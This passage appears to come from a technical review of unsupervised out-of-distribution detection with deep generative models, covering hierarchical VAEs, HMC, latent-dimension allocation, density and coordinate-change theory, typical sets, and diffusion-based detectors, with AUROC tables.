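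How much this matters depends on the model. A three-layer greyscale HVAE has only two useful values of k, so if both work, choosing the better one may help little. The paper gives only the better AUROC for each outlier set, so the size of the benefit is unknown. On CIFAR-10 the choice determines whether the method works at all, and a ten-layer BIVA has nine values to choose from.

For practical use, the paper proposes a different rule that needs no outliers. The operator computes LLR^{>k} at every k for held-out familiar images. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its score differs significantly from these reference scores at any k. If it differs at several levels, the operator uses the level with the largest difference. The reported AUROCs do not measure how well this rule works.

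Under this rule, every extra level adds false alarms. If each level wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, two levels can flag up to 10%, and BIVA's nine levels can flag up to 45%, or 37% if the levels err independently. To keep the total at 5%, each of the nine levels would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.56%, and stricter thresholds also miss more outliers. A model with 78 layers has 77 levels, and each would need a rate of about 0.065%. With 10,000 reference images, each threshold would then depend on the six or seven most extreme ones.

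The rule also flags a score that "differs", which could include an unusually low one. If so, the HVAE might detect house numbers at k = 1 because their scores are too low. But a low score is supposed to mean that the upper layers predict the lower ones well, so the detector would succeed for a reason that contradicts the method's explanation.

If the colour HVAE has three layers, as the appendix describes, its reconstructions at k = 3 do not depend on the image. Yet house numbers still get a higher average score than CIFAR-10 photographs at k = 3. Part of the difference at k = 2 may therefore come from how far an image's pixels lie from the model's usual output, regardless of what the top layer encodes.

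BIVA has better likelihoods than the HVAE and detects outliers better, which led Havtorn and colleagues to suggest that larger models with better likelihoods may improve detection further. Two models are weak evidence for such a trend, especially since BIVA also has more layers, a different division of latent values and a different encoder. Its encoder combines bottom-up and top-down paths, so its AUROC of 0.891 shows that some top-down inference is compatible with detection, but not whether purely top-down models such as NVAE can also detect outliers.

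### Posterior collapse and a combined score

Whatever k the operator chooses, the layers above it must contain information about the image. If they have collapsed, the model fills in the lower layers from effectively random noise, and L^{>k} compares every image with the same range of generated images. The score can still vary with brightness or contrast, but it cannot measure how well the upper layers describe the image.

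To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues proposed an "informative" hierarchical VAE in 2022. Its training strengthens the connections between an image and its latent variables at each layer. They also replaced the choice of a single k with an adaptive likelihood ratio that selectively combines information from several layers. They report that their method separates familiar from unfamiliar images much better than earlier unsupervised methods.

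Better training makes the upper layers useful, while the adaptive ratio avoids relying on a single layer that may be wrong for a particular outlier. A comparison with the original method would have to test these two changes separately, because better training could also improve the original score. Combining layers does not by itself solve the problem of choosing among them, because the rule that weights them must work without examples of the outliers if the detector is to remain unsupervised.

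*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) studies collapse in a simpler model, a hierarchical VAE with two latent levels and only linear maps, and proves that one cause is an encoder that learns its own variance. Such an encoder can match the prior exactly and so avoid the KL penalty, which is impossible if its variance is fixed at a value different from the prior's. Experiments suggest that the linear theory also predicts collapse in non-linear models. The result is relevant to the detector because the HVAE's encoder learns a variance for every latent value. Skip connections and free bits reduce the risk of collapse, but they do not remove this cause.

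### Sampling the posterior more accurately

A poor Gaussian approximation to the true posterior can also hide an outlier, which is why Havtorn and colleagues used importance sampling. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead moves the encoder's samples towards the true posterior, in five steps:

1. Draw a starting value of z from the encoder.
2. Draw a random momentum r.
3. Move z and r through several small steps that follow the gradient of log p(x, z).
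4. Accept the new values with probability min{1, exp(H_old − H_new)}, where H = −log p(x, z) + ½‖r‖², and otherwise keep the old z.
5. Repeat from step 2.

After enough repetitions, the samples follow the true posterior even if it is far from Gaussian.

Peis, Ma and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models*, combined HMC with a hierarchical VAE in order to fill in missing values in data of mixed types. A hierarchy makes HMC unstable, because a small change in a high layer can change every layer below it and produce enormous gradients. They solved this by writing each layer as

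h_l = μ_l(h_{l+1}) + σ_l(h_{l+1}) ε_l

where neural networks compute μ_l and σ_l. HMC then samples the noise values ε_l, which are independent standard Gaussians under the prior, instead of the layers h_l themselves. Peis and colleagues also widened the encoder's starting distribution, since samples that start in a small region of high density may hardly move. Their model filled in missing values better than earlier VAEs and made better predictions from incomplete data.

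Outlier detection did not improve along with reconstruction. Haoran Peng's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Outlier Detection with Hierarchical VAEs and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, reports that Peis and colleagues found that both the hierarchy and HMC made detection worse. Peng tested this again on image sets, comparing a VAE with one layer of 90 latent values to one with three layers of 30, and training each with and without HMC.

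The table gives AUROCs for four scores. The distance score is the average distance between an image's latent code and its 20 nearest neighbours among the training codes. The complexity correction and WAIC use reconstruction accuracy instead of likelihood, because likelihood is hard to estimate with HMC.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Score | One layer | Three layers | One layer, HMC | Three layers, HMC |
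|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | Reconstruction | 0.133 | 0.179 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | Latent distance | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.921 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | Complexity correction | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | WAIC, ten models | 0.459 | 0.891 | 0.539 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Reconstruction | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.133 |
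| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Latent distance | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Complexity correction | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | WAIC, ten models | 0.688 | 0.593 | 0.757 | 0.651 |

Peng concludes that a hierarchy helps detection and that HMC makes little difference overall, but the evidence for the hierarchy is mixed. Adding layers raised WAIC's AUROC from 0.459 to 0.891 on digits but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.593 on house numbers. With more layers, the complexity correction improved most on random noise, where its AUROC for the CIFAR-10 models without HMC rose from 0.069 to 0.704. Peng found that the three-layer model reconstructed noise worst, so the subtracted file size no longer outweighed the reconstruction error.

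HMC also had large effects in both directions that the overall finding does not show. It improved the latent distance score on house numbers from 0.726 to 0.908 with one layer, but made the same score worse on digits. Reconstruction remained a poor detector because HMC improved the reconstruction of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the best distance scores were unreliable, since none of the CIFAR-10 models scored above 0.009 when the outliers were random noise.

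Peng also adapted likelihood regret, scoring each image by how much HMC improved its reconstruction. With three layers, the method reached 0.898 on digits and 0.688 on house numbers. He had tuned HMC's step size on familiar images, and on outliers the sampler tended to accept nearly every move or reject nearly every one. The score could therefore miss an outlier because the step size was wrong. Tuning the step size for each image and running HMC for longer might help, but training with HMC was already about 50 times slower than ordinary training.

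These experiments do not show whether HMC would improve LLR^{>k}. HMC produces samples but not their density, which the ELBO requires, so one cannot simply insert them into the formula. Peng's latent layers are also independent under the prior, and the decoder combines them. The score by Havtorn and colleagues relies on conditional priors that predict lower layers from upper ones, which Peng's model lacks.

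### Dividing the latent dimensions

The sizes of the latent layers turn out to have a large effect on detection. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, retrained three-layer models with many different divisions, which also provides an independent check on the original results. They fixed a total budget b and made each of the N layers smaller than the one below it by a constant ratio r. The size of layer i is then

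l_i = b (1 − r) r^{i−1} / (1 − r^N)

For example, b = 32, N = 3 and r = 0.5 give 18.3, 9.1 and 4.6, which they rounded to 18, 9 and 5. They also tried divisions that do not shrink steadily, including one with three nearly equal layers.

The paper's description of the score wrongly states that L^{>k} takes the higher layers from the prior, when it takes the lower ones. The caption of the reconstruction figure describes the correct version, with only the top layer coming from the encoder, so the mistake may be confined to the text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over repeated runs.

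| Division of the latent layers | FashionMNIST and MNIST | MNIST and FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CIFAR-10 and CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.942 | 0.310 | 0.704 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.880 | 0.965 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| r = 0.75 | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| Nearly equal layers | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Sizes used by Havtorn and colleagues | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.931 |

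The best ratios were 0.75 for FashionMNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. With r = 0.1, the colour model's AUROC on house numbers falls to 0.310, which is worse than chance. Its top layer then has only two values, which can hold very little information about what a photograph depicts.

Williamson and colleagues used the original layer sizes and confirmed that the score detects digits and house numbers far better than the ELBO had in the original experiments. But their greyscale results were weaker than the original ones. The model trained on FashionMNIST reached 0.917 on digits instead of 0.986, and the one trained on MNIST reached 0.892 on clothes instead of 0.999. Their decoder may explain some of this difference, because it used a more flexible distribution for the greyscale pixels than the original black-or-white one. Their tables also label the score LLR^{>k} without specifying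 k.

On house numbers, the new average of 0.873 is higher than the original 0.811, but its standard deviation is 0.127, so the same design can produce a good detector in one run and a mediocre one in another. Havtorn and colleagues report no standard deviations for their AUROCs, so small differences between their results and those of other methods mean little. The supposedly optimal ratio for CIFAR-10 beats the original division on house numbers by only 0.007, which is also too small to mean much, and it raises slightly more false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers (46.0% against 42.8%). The gain on CelebA, from 0.931 to 0.965, is more convincing because both standard deviations are about 0.014.

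The budget is also less fixed than it seems. Williamson and colleagues say they kept the original arrangement of the latent variables, in which the lowest greyscale layer is a 14 × 14 grid. A size of 14 for that layer would then mean 14 values at each of 196 positions, or 2,744 in total. Their best division for FashionMNIST, 14, 10 and 8, would have 2,762 latent values, compared with 1,592 for the original 8, 16 and 8. Extra values alone cannot explain the improvement, since the division with r = 0.1 has even more and does worst. But the comparison changes the total capacity as well as the ratio, and the true ratio between the two lowest layers is far from 0.75.

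Their theory adds little support for a particular ratio. They assume that detection quality is a sum f(l₁) + … + f(l_N), where f gives the usefulness of a layer of a given size. They then argue that some ratio r between 0 and 1 maximises this sum, because a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Their interval excludes 0, however, so they also need to rule out the possibility that the sum approaches its highest value only as r shrinks to 0. Even a complete proof would show only that a best ratio exists, not what it is or whether it is much better than the others.

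Under the assumption of diminishing returns, where each additional dimension in a layer helps less than the one before, the sum is actually largest when all layers are the same size (r = 1). But the nearly equal divisions did worse than the best ratio on every pair in the table. Layers at different heights probably have different uses, so a single function f cannot describe them all.

Finding the best ratio also required outliers. Williamson and colleagues trained a model for each of four ratios and chose the one that detected the test outliers best, without holding back any outlier sets for a final check. For a given training set, the best ratio was the same for nearly every outlier set, so an operator might be able to tune on one kind of outlier and detect another. They also estimated how much information the top layer holds about the image, which doesn't require outliers. This estimate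 increased with the ratio, so maximising it would have selected 0.75, the largest ratio they tried, for every training set, but 0.75 was best only for FashionMNIST.

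## Whether the fault lies in the trained model or in density itself

Havtorn and colleagues used examples of outliers to choose k, and Williamson and colleagues used them to choose the sizes of the latent layers. A better density model might make such choices unnecessary if the failures of 2018 came from badly fitted models, but even a perfect model would not help if density is the wrong quantity to measure.

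### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh assume a model that has learned the true density exactly, which rules out errors of training or architecture. They propose that, under such ideal conditions, a detector's verdict should not depend on how one describes an object, provided one can convert between the descriptions without losing information. Density breaks this rule. By the change-of-variables formula that flows rely on, an invertible change of coordinates y = f(x) gives

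p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose a machine makes cubes whose side length x, in centimetres, lies between 0 and 1 and has density p(x) = 2x. One could equally well record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³. Dividing p(x) by the derivatives of these, 2x and 3x², gives a density of 1 for the face area and 2/(3x) for the volume. The last column shows which cubes a detector flags if it rejects the 5% with the lowest density.

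| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Flagged cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.2 | 1.8 | sides below 0.224 |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | no basis for choosing |
| Volume | 6.67 | 0.74 | sides above 0.975 |

The cubes are the same in every row and each density is exact, yet recording volume instead of side length reverses the ranking.

The face area x² has a flat density because x² is the cumulative distribution function of the side length x. Le Lan and Dinh use the same idea in many dimensions, replacing each value with its cumulative probability given the values before it. This turns any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one. A density threshold then cannot distinguish between inputs, because they all have the same density, and a typicality test accepts every input, because every log density equals the average.

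They also prove that changing a single coordinate can impose almost any ranking. For a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, replacing the last coordinate x_D with the integral of p/s from 0 to x_D makes the new density equal to s(x). Even when the overall distribution must stay the same, an invertible map in two or more dimensions can exchange the densities of two chosen points. Outliers are therefore not guaranteed to land in the Gaussian's low-density regions, even if a flow's latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian.

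The effect can be large for images because it adds up over pixels. Image files store brightness roughly as the square root of light intensity. If v is the stored brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, converting it to intensity, v², adds log₂(2v) bits to the negative log-likelihood of each value. When one image's stored values are all half those of another, the conversion therefore lowers its negative log-likelihood by one bit per value relative to the other's. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under the 2018 Glow was 1.075 bits per value, so the choice of brightness scale could create or remove a gap of that size between dark and bright images.

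Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a region of colour space 1,000 times smaller than the black ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. Density and typicality therefore both single out the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, instead of the white ones, which most viewers would pick out as unusual.

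This argument applies directly only to continuous densities. PixelCNN++ gives each image a probability, and relabelling the 256 brightness levels would not change that probability. Yet PixelCNN++ also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs, so the choice of coordinates cannot explain every failure. Le Lan and Dinh reply that discrete data involve a similar choice, because someone must decide how finely to divide the values and therefore which inputs count as identical.

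### Ratios and the outliers they assume

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which leaves p(x)/r(x) unchanged. In the cube example, if r is uniform over side length, the ratio is 2x/1 = 2x in terms of side length and [2/(3x)] / [1/(3x²)] = 2x in terms of volume.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that Bishop interpreted his density threshold as such a ratio, with a uniform density in the denominator. A density that is uniform in one coordinate may not be uniform in another. If outliers are uniform over volume, their density over side length is 3x², and the ratio 2x/3x² gives back the reversed ranking. The two rankings disagree because thresholding the density of side length assumes outliers with uniformly distributed side lengths, while thresholding the density of volume assumes uniformly distributed volumes.

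The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the ratio of the familiar density to the outliers' actual density catches the most outliers at any given false-alarm rate. The background and complexity corrections replace that unknown outlier density with a guess. The hierarchical score LLR^{>k} is also unaffected by a change of pixel coordinates, because the change shifts the ELBO and L^{>k} by the same amount. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but a ratio can still fail if its denominator suits the wrong outliers, as happened with the JPEG2000 correction on MNIST.

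### Why no score detects every kind of outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector can beat chance against every possible outlier distribution. They allow the detector to know the familiar distribution P exactly and to compute any single number φ(x) from an input. The proof requires only that different inputs often share the same value of φ. One can then construct an undetectable distribution Q:

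1. Draw a familiar input x from P and compute φ(x).
2. Replace x with an input that has the same value of φ, using different preferences among such inputs from those of P.
3. Let Q be the distribution of the replacements.

The values of φ have the same distribution under P and Q, so any threshold flags the same share of samples from each, and the AUROC is 0.5.

For example, let P be a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and φ its log density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating each point about the origin onto a single diagonal line changes the distribution drastically but keeps each point's distance, and therefore its likelihood. A scatter plot of many rotated points would show the line. A detector that scores one point at a time by its likelihood cannot distinguish the rotated points from ordinary draws, and neither can a typicality test, because it also uses only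 the likelihood.

The theorem also covers elaborate scores, since each reduces an input to one number. But it only guarantees that some undetectable distribution Q exists, and Q may not matter in practice. For a model of photographs, Q could consist of ordinary photographs mixed in slightly unusual proportions. The theorem therefore does not imply that images of house numbers are hard to detect, but it does mean that a claim to detect outliers in general is incomplete without specifying which outliers are relevant.

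### When a worse model detects better

The most accurate density model is not necessarily the best detector, because the best score depends on the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues this with Bayes' rule. The odds that x is an outlier are proportional to q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of outliers and p is the density of in-distribution data, so p(x) alone does not determine the odds.

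In the paper's example, familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with adjustable mean μ and variance 1. It fits the familiar data perfectly at μ = 0, but detection is best as μ goes to −∞, where the KL divergence from the familiar data, μ²/2, becomes infinite. The perfect model assigns the same likelihood to inputs around −2 as to inputs around 2, so it wrongly flags familiar inputs around −2. A model centred far to the left assigns lower likelihood the further right an input lies, which is the ideal ranking for detecting these outliers.

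The next table gives the exact AUROCs and adds a case that the paper does not consider, with outliers centred on −2.

| Model mean μ | KL divergence | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −∞ | ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The infinitely bad model detects the outliers better than the perfect model only because its error happens to match them. If outliers are equally likely to come from either side, the perfect model gives the best possible ranking. The example is therefore good evidence that fitting the data and detecting outliers are different goals, but not that a poor fit is useful when the outliers are unknown.

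The paper reports a similar conflict on real data. It fits a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to features that a ResNet-50 classifier extracts from ImageNet photographs. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix makes the mixture fit the familiar features worse but steadily improves detection on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the training set. The fitted covariance gives great weight to small deviations in directions where familiar features hardly vary, whereas the identity weights all directions equally. Equal weighting evidently suits these outliers better, but results on one collection don't show that it would suit others.

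Flows show no simple trend either. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the worst likelihoods detect CIFAR-10 poorly. Detection improves as likelihoods improve, but eventually gets worse again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same point on a known density. They treated a pretrained Glow as the source of all familiar images and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but detected CelebA faces slightly better (AUROC 0.98 versus 0.96). Its errors lowered the log-likelihood of faces more than that of familiar images.

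A perfect density can also reflect distinctions that don't matter to the operator. *Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a model that distinguishes breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Every dog then looks 100 times as unusual as any cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. Modelling only the species would remove the difference, but someone has to decide that only species matters.

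### What an algorithm can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect outliers. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), treats both AUROC and risk, the average cost of wrong decisions. It pairs each familiar distribution with an outlier distribution and considers whole collections of such pairs. For AUROC, a collection is learnable if one algorithm, trained on n familiar examples, satisfies the following for every pair in it:

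E[best AUROC − achieved AUROC] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to 0 as n grows

The best AUROC is the highest that any scoring function in a given set can reach on that pair. The definition therefore requires only that the algorithm eventually do as well as the set allows, which may fall short of perfect detection.

Fang and colleagues prove that the collection of all possible pairs of familiar and outlier distributions is not learnable, because the two distributions can overlap. In the Gaussian example, the familiar data are the same whether the outliers lie around 2 or around −2, so the algorithm cannot determine which ranking to learn. The best ranking for each case achieves an AUROC of 0.921, but no single ranking can average more than 0.855 over the two. Any ranking the algorithm learns must therefore fall short of 0.921 by at least 0.066 in at least one case, however many familiar examples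 it is trained on.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be a problem when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that the collection of all non-overlapping pairs of distributions is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite number helps because an algorithm could in principle memorise every familiar input and reject all others. Digital images meet this condition, but memorising them is impractical because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels.

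The prospects are better when only a finite number of familiar distributions can occur, a case Fang and colleagues consider closer to practice. Detection is then learnable in terms of risk exactly when the classifiers and the distributions satisfy a compatibility condition. Some such condition is needed because the training data do not determine which outliers will appear, so the algorithm needs one classifier that does nearly as well as possible against all the outliers that might accompany those data. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

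### How a tiny error can reverse the ranking

These limits do not explain why a flow trained on photographs gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error. They assume that the two image distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no image can come from both. House numbers would then have zero density under the true distribution of photographs, and no change of coordinates could make that density positive, so a perfect model would detect every house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

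An almost perfect model can still rank outliers above familiar images. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that moves 1% of the total probability to the outliers, spread evenly, gives each familiar image a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each outlier 10⁻⁶. Every outlier is then more probable than every familiar image, although the average log-likelihood of familiar images has dropped by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average drops by only 0.0001 nats.

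The same reasoning can account for the 2018 result, in which the density of house numbers was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of photographs. Suppose that the flow puts a millionth of its probability on house numbers, and that density is even within each of the two regions. The photographs' region must then have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the house numbers' region. In 3,072 dimensions, it needs to be only about 2.1 times as wide in each direction to have that much more volume. Misplacing that millionth would lower the average log-likelihood of photographs by a millionth of a nat, which is too little to detect in a test on held-out images, and the flow would generate a house number about once in a million samples.

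Zhang and colleagues think such a difference in volume is plausible because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured image than into a smooth one. They also trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of specified outliers, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows, and found that the likelihood of familiar images could remain high. The model can therefore represent better solutions than ordinary maximum likelihood training finds.

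### The case against typical sets

The rival explanation is that house numbers lie in a region of the true distribution with high density but very low probability, outside its typical set. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from this view in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* and propose a test that flags inputs that a learned mapping does not turn into white noise. Zhang and colleagues reject the explanation because it requires the two image sets to overlap, which would make error-free detection impossible and allow a wrong model to outperform the true one.

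Neither consequence refutes the view that the distributions overlap. The unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, familiar points drawn from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions almost never fall near its centre, so a detector can identify outliers there with almost no error. It is surprising that a wrong model could detect unfamiliar inputs better than a correct one, but this follows from the mathematics of overlapping distributions and does not show that these image sets are disjoint.

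A stronger objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads, although that sequence is the most probable. Swapping it in for a sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability, because the all-heads sequence is 3²⁵, or about 8 × 10¹¹, times as probable. Smallness and high probability therefore do not single out the typical set. Its members have nearly equal probabilities, but detection does not require this.

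The choice of statistic is also open. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian looks atypical by its length but typical by the average of its coordinates. A vector of 3,072 ones has a typical length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0.

The success of typicality tests does not settle the dispute. A test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch outliers even if estimation error produced those likelihoods. The test proposed by Nalisnick and colleagues may therefore work because of the estimation error that Zhang and colleagues describe.

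### Which claims conflict

The main factual disagreement is about how much density the true distribution of photographs has at an image of a house number. The typical-set explanation requires this density to be high, while Zhang and colleagues assume it is zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports of the two distributions, photographs and house numbers, are completely disjoint. They observe that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs would make the density positive everywhere, and a change of coordinates could then change which images have higher density.

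That reply is correct, but it may have little practical effect. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and that the root-mean-square difference between a house number and every possible photograph is at least 0.1. The house number's log density is about 49.5 nats per value lower than a noisy photograph's. To reverse the order, a change of coordinates would have to stretch the space around photographs about 10²¹ times as much, in each direction, as the space around house numbers. Ordinary changes of brightness scale have a far smaller effect. The coordinate argument matters far more when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar densities, as with the cubes.

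Havtorn and colleagues seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues when they call high likelihoods for outliers with familiar low-level features "both expected and desirable". In their view, generic low-level features let the model compress its data well. The example of the misplaced millionth shows that the resulting errors on house numbers need barely affect this compression. The same likelihoods are still wrong as estimates of a density that is really zero. The two groups judge the model by different standards, and both can be right about a model trained on finite data. But if the supports are disjoint, a perfect model would not give outliers high likelihoods, so Havtorn and colleagues' expectation cannot hold for all density models.

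Zhang and colleagues favour better models, with architectures and training objectives that lower the density outside the familiar data, while Havtorn and colleagues keep the model and change the score. Changing the score means assuming that outliers have familiar low-level features but unfamiliar content.

The impossibility results concern whether one method can handle every outlier distribution, while the estimation-error argument is meant to explain failures on particular image sets, so Zhang and colleagues can consistently defend both. The Bayes argument that p(x) is not enough depends on the inlier and outlier distributions overlapping. Where p(x) is exactly zero, any input that occurs must be an outlier whatever q is, so a perfect density would be enough to identify it. The flows and autoregressive models in these experiments assign every image a positive likelihood, so their users still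 need assumptions about outliers even if the true supports never overlap.

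## Diffusion models as detectors, from 2022

Zhang and colleagues attributed the reversed likelihoods to imperfect models, which suggests that better models should help. Diffusion models generate far better images than the flows and VAEs of 2018, and since 2022 several groups have used them to detect unfamiliar inputs. They are also closely related to hierarchical VAEs, so their scores can be compared with LLR^{>k}.

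### A hierarchy with a fixed encoder

A diffusion model adds noise to an image in many small steps, often 1,000, and trains a network to undo them. The noisy version at step t is

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

where x₀ is the original image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At a_t = 0.5, the image and the noise each have a weight of 0.71. At the last step, T, almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

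The noisy versions x₁, …, x_T act as latent layers, and the noising procedure acts as the encoder. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) accordingly describes diffusion models as a variant of VAEs whose latent variable has as many dimensions as the input. The likelihood bound is

log p(x₀) ≥ E[log p(x₀|x₁)] − Σ_{t=2}^{T} E[KL(q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x₀) ‖ p(x_{t−1}|x_t))] − KL(q(x_T|x₀) ‖ p(x_T))

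A diffusion model's variational bound has one KL term per layer, like the ELBO of a hierarchical VAE with top-down inference. When both distributions in a term are Gaussians with the same variance, the term equals w_t E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖², where ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise ε and w_t depends only on how fast a_t falls. The bound is therefore mostly a weighted sum of noise-prediction errors.

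A hierarchical VAE has to learn what to store in each layer, and its upper layers can collapse. In a diffusion model, the noise determines in advance what each layer stores, because it hides fine detail first and large shapes last. The top layer holds almost no information by design. Every layer is as large as the image, so the noise, not the layer's size, limits how much it can hold.

The low-noise terms have a large influence on the bound, much as the lowest layers do in a hierarchical VAE. With the noise schedule Ho and colleagues used in 2020, the weight w_t at step 2 is nearly 60 times the weight at step 100. These terms also favour smooth images. In a patch of 100 pixels with the same brightness, averaging the noisy pixels reveals that brightness almost exactly, so a network can predict the noise with a squared error of about 0.01 per pixel. If the pixels instead vary independently,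 and by much more than the noise, the network cannot separate noise from texture and the error is close to 1.

### The reversal persists

Two papers measured how well a diffusion model's likelihood detects unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) used the bound on the likelihood. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a nearly exact likelihood, computed by following a deterministic path from image to noise and tracking the change in volume, as in a flow. The table gives the AUROCs.

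| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Heng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.105 | not tested |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | not tested | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.974 |

The failures match those of 2018 and run in the same direction. A loose bound cannot be the cause, since the nearly exact likelihood fails too. Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model failed in the same way. Better image generation has evidently not removed the problem.

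Subtracting the compressed file size raises the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 0.921 in one study and 0.870 in the other. But with SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.973 with this correction and Heng and colleagues only 0.080, so implementation details can determine whether a score works.

### Reconstruction from many noise levels

Most of the new detectors compare an image with a reconstruction of it. An ordinary autoencoder needs a bottleneck of the right size for this. If its latent code is too small, it reconstructs even familiar images badly, and if the code is too large, it reconstructs everything well. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, use noise as a bottleneck that the operator can adjust after training. Their procedure has four steps:

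1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels, evenly spaced from slight to complete.
2. Remove the noise from each version with the trained model.
3. Measure the distance between each reconstruction and the original in two ways, by mean squared pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from the two images.
4. Express each of the 200 distances in standard deviations from its average on held-out familiar images, and average the results. A high average marks the image as unfamiliar.

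Reconstructing from level t keeps the information in x_t and draws every lower layer from the model. Havtorn and colleagues likewise draw the k lowest layers of a hierarchical VAE from the model, so t corresponds to k. In a model trained on SVHN, reconstructed house numbers still resembled the originals at noise levels of 500 to 600 out of 1,000, while reconstructions of unfamiliar images began to look different from the originals after level 100. Above about 700, the model mostly generated new images regardless of the input. Averaging over all the levels avoids having to choose one, but includes some that are uninformative.

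The next table gives AUROCs for the full method and for each distance alone. The last column gives results for a simpler method that reconstructs only from level 250 and uses pixel error.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Both distances | Pixel error | LPIPS | One level, pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.979 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.602 |
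| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.918 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 1.000 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
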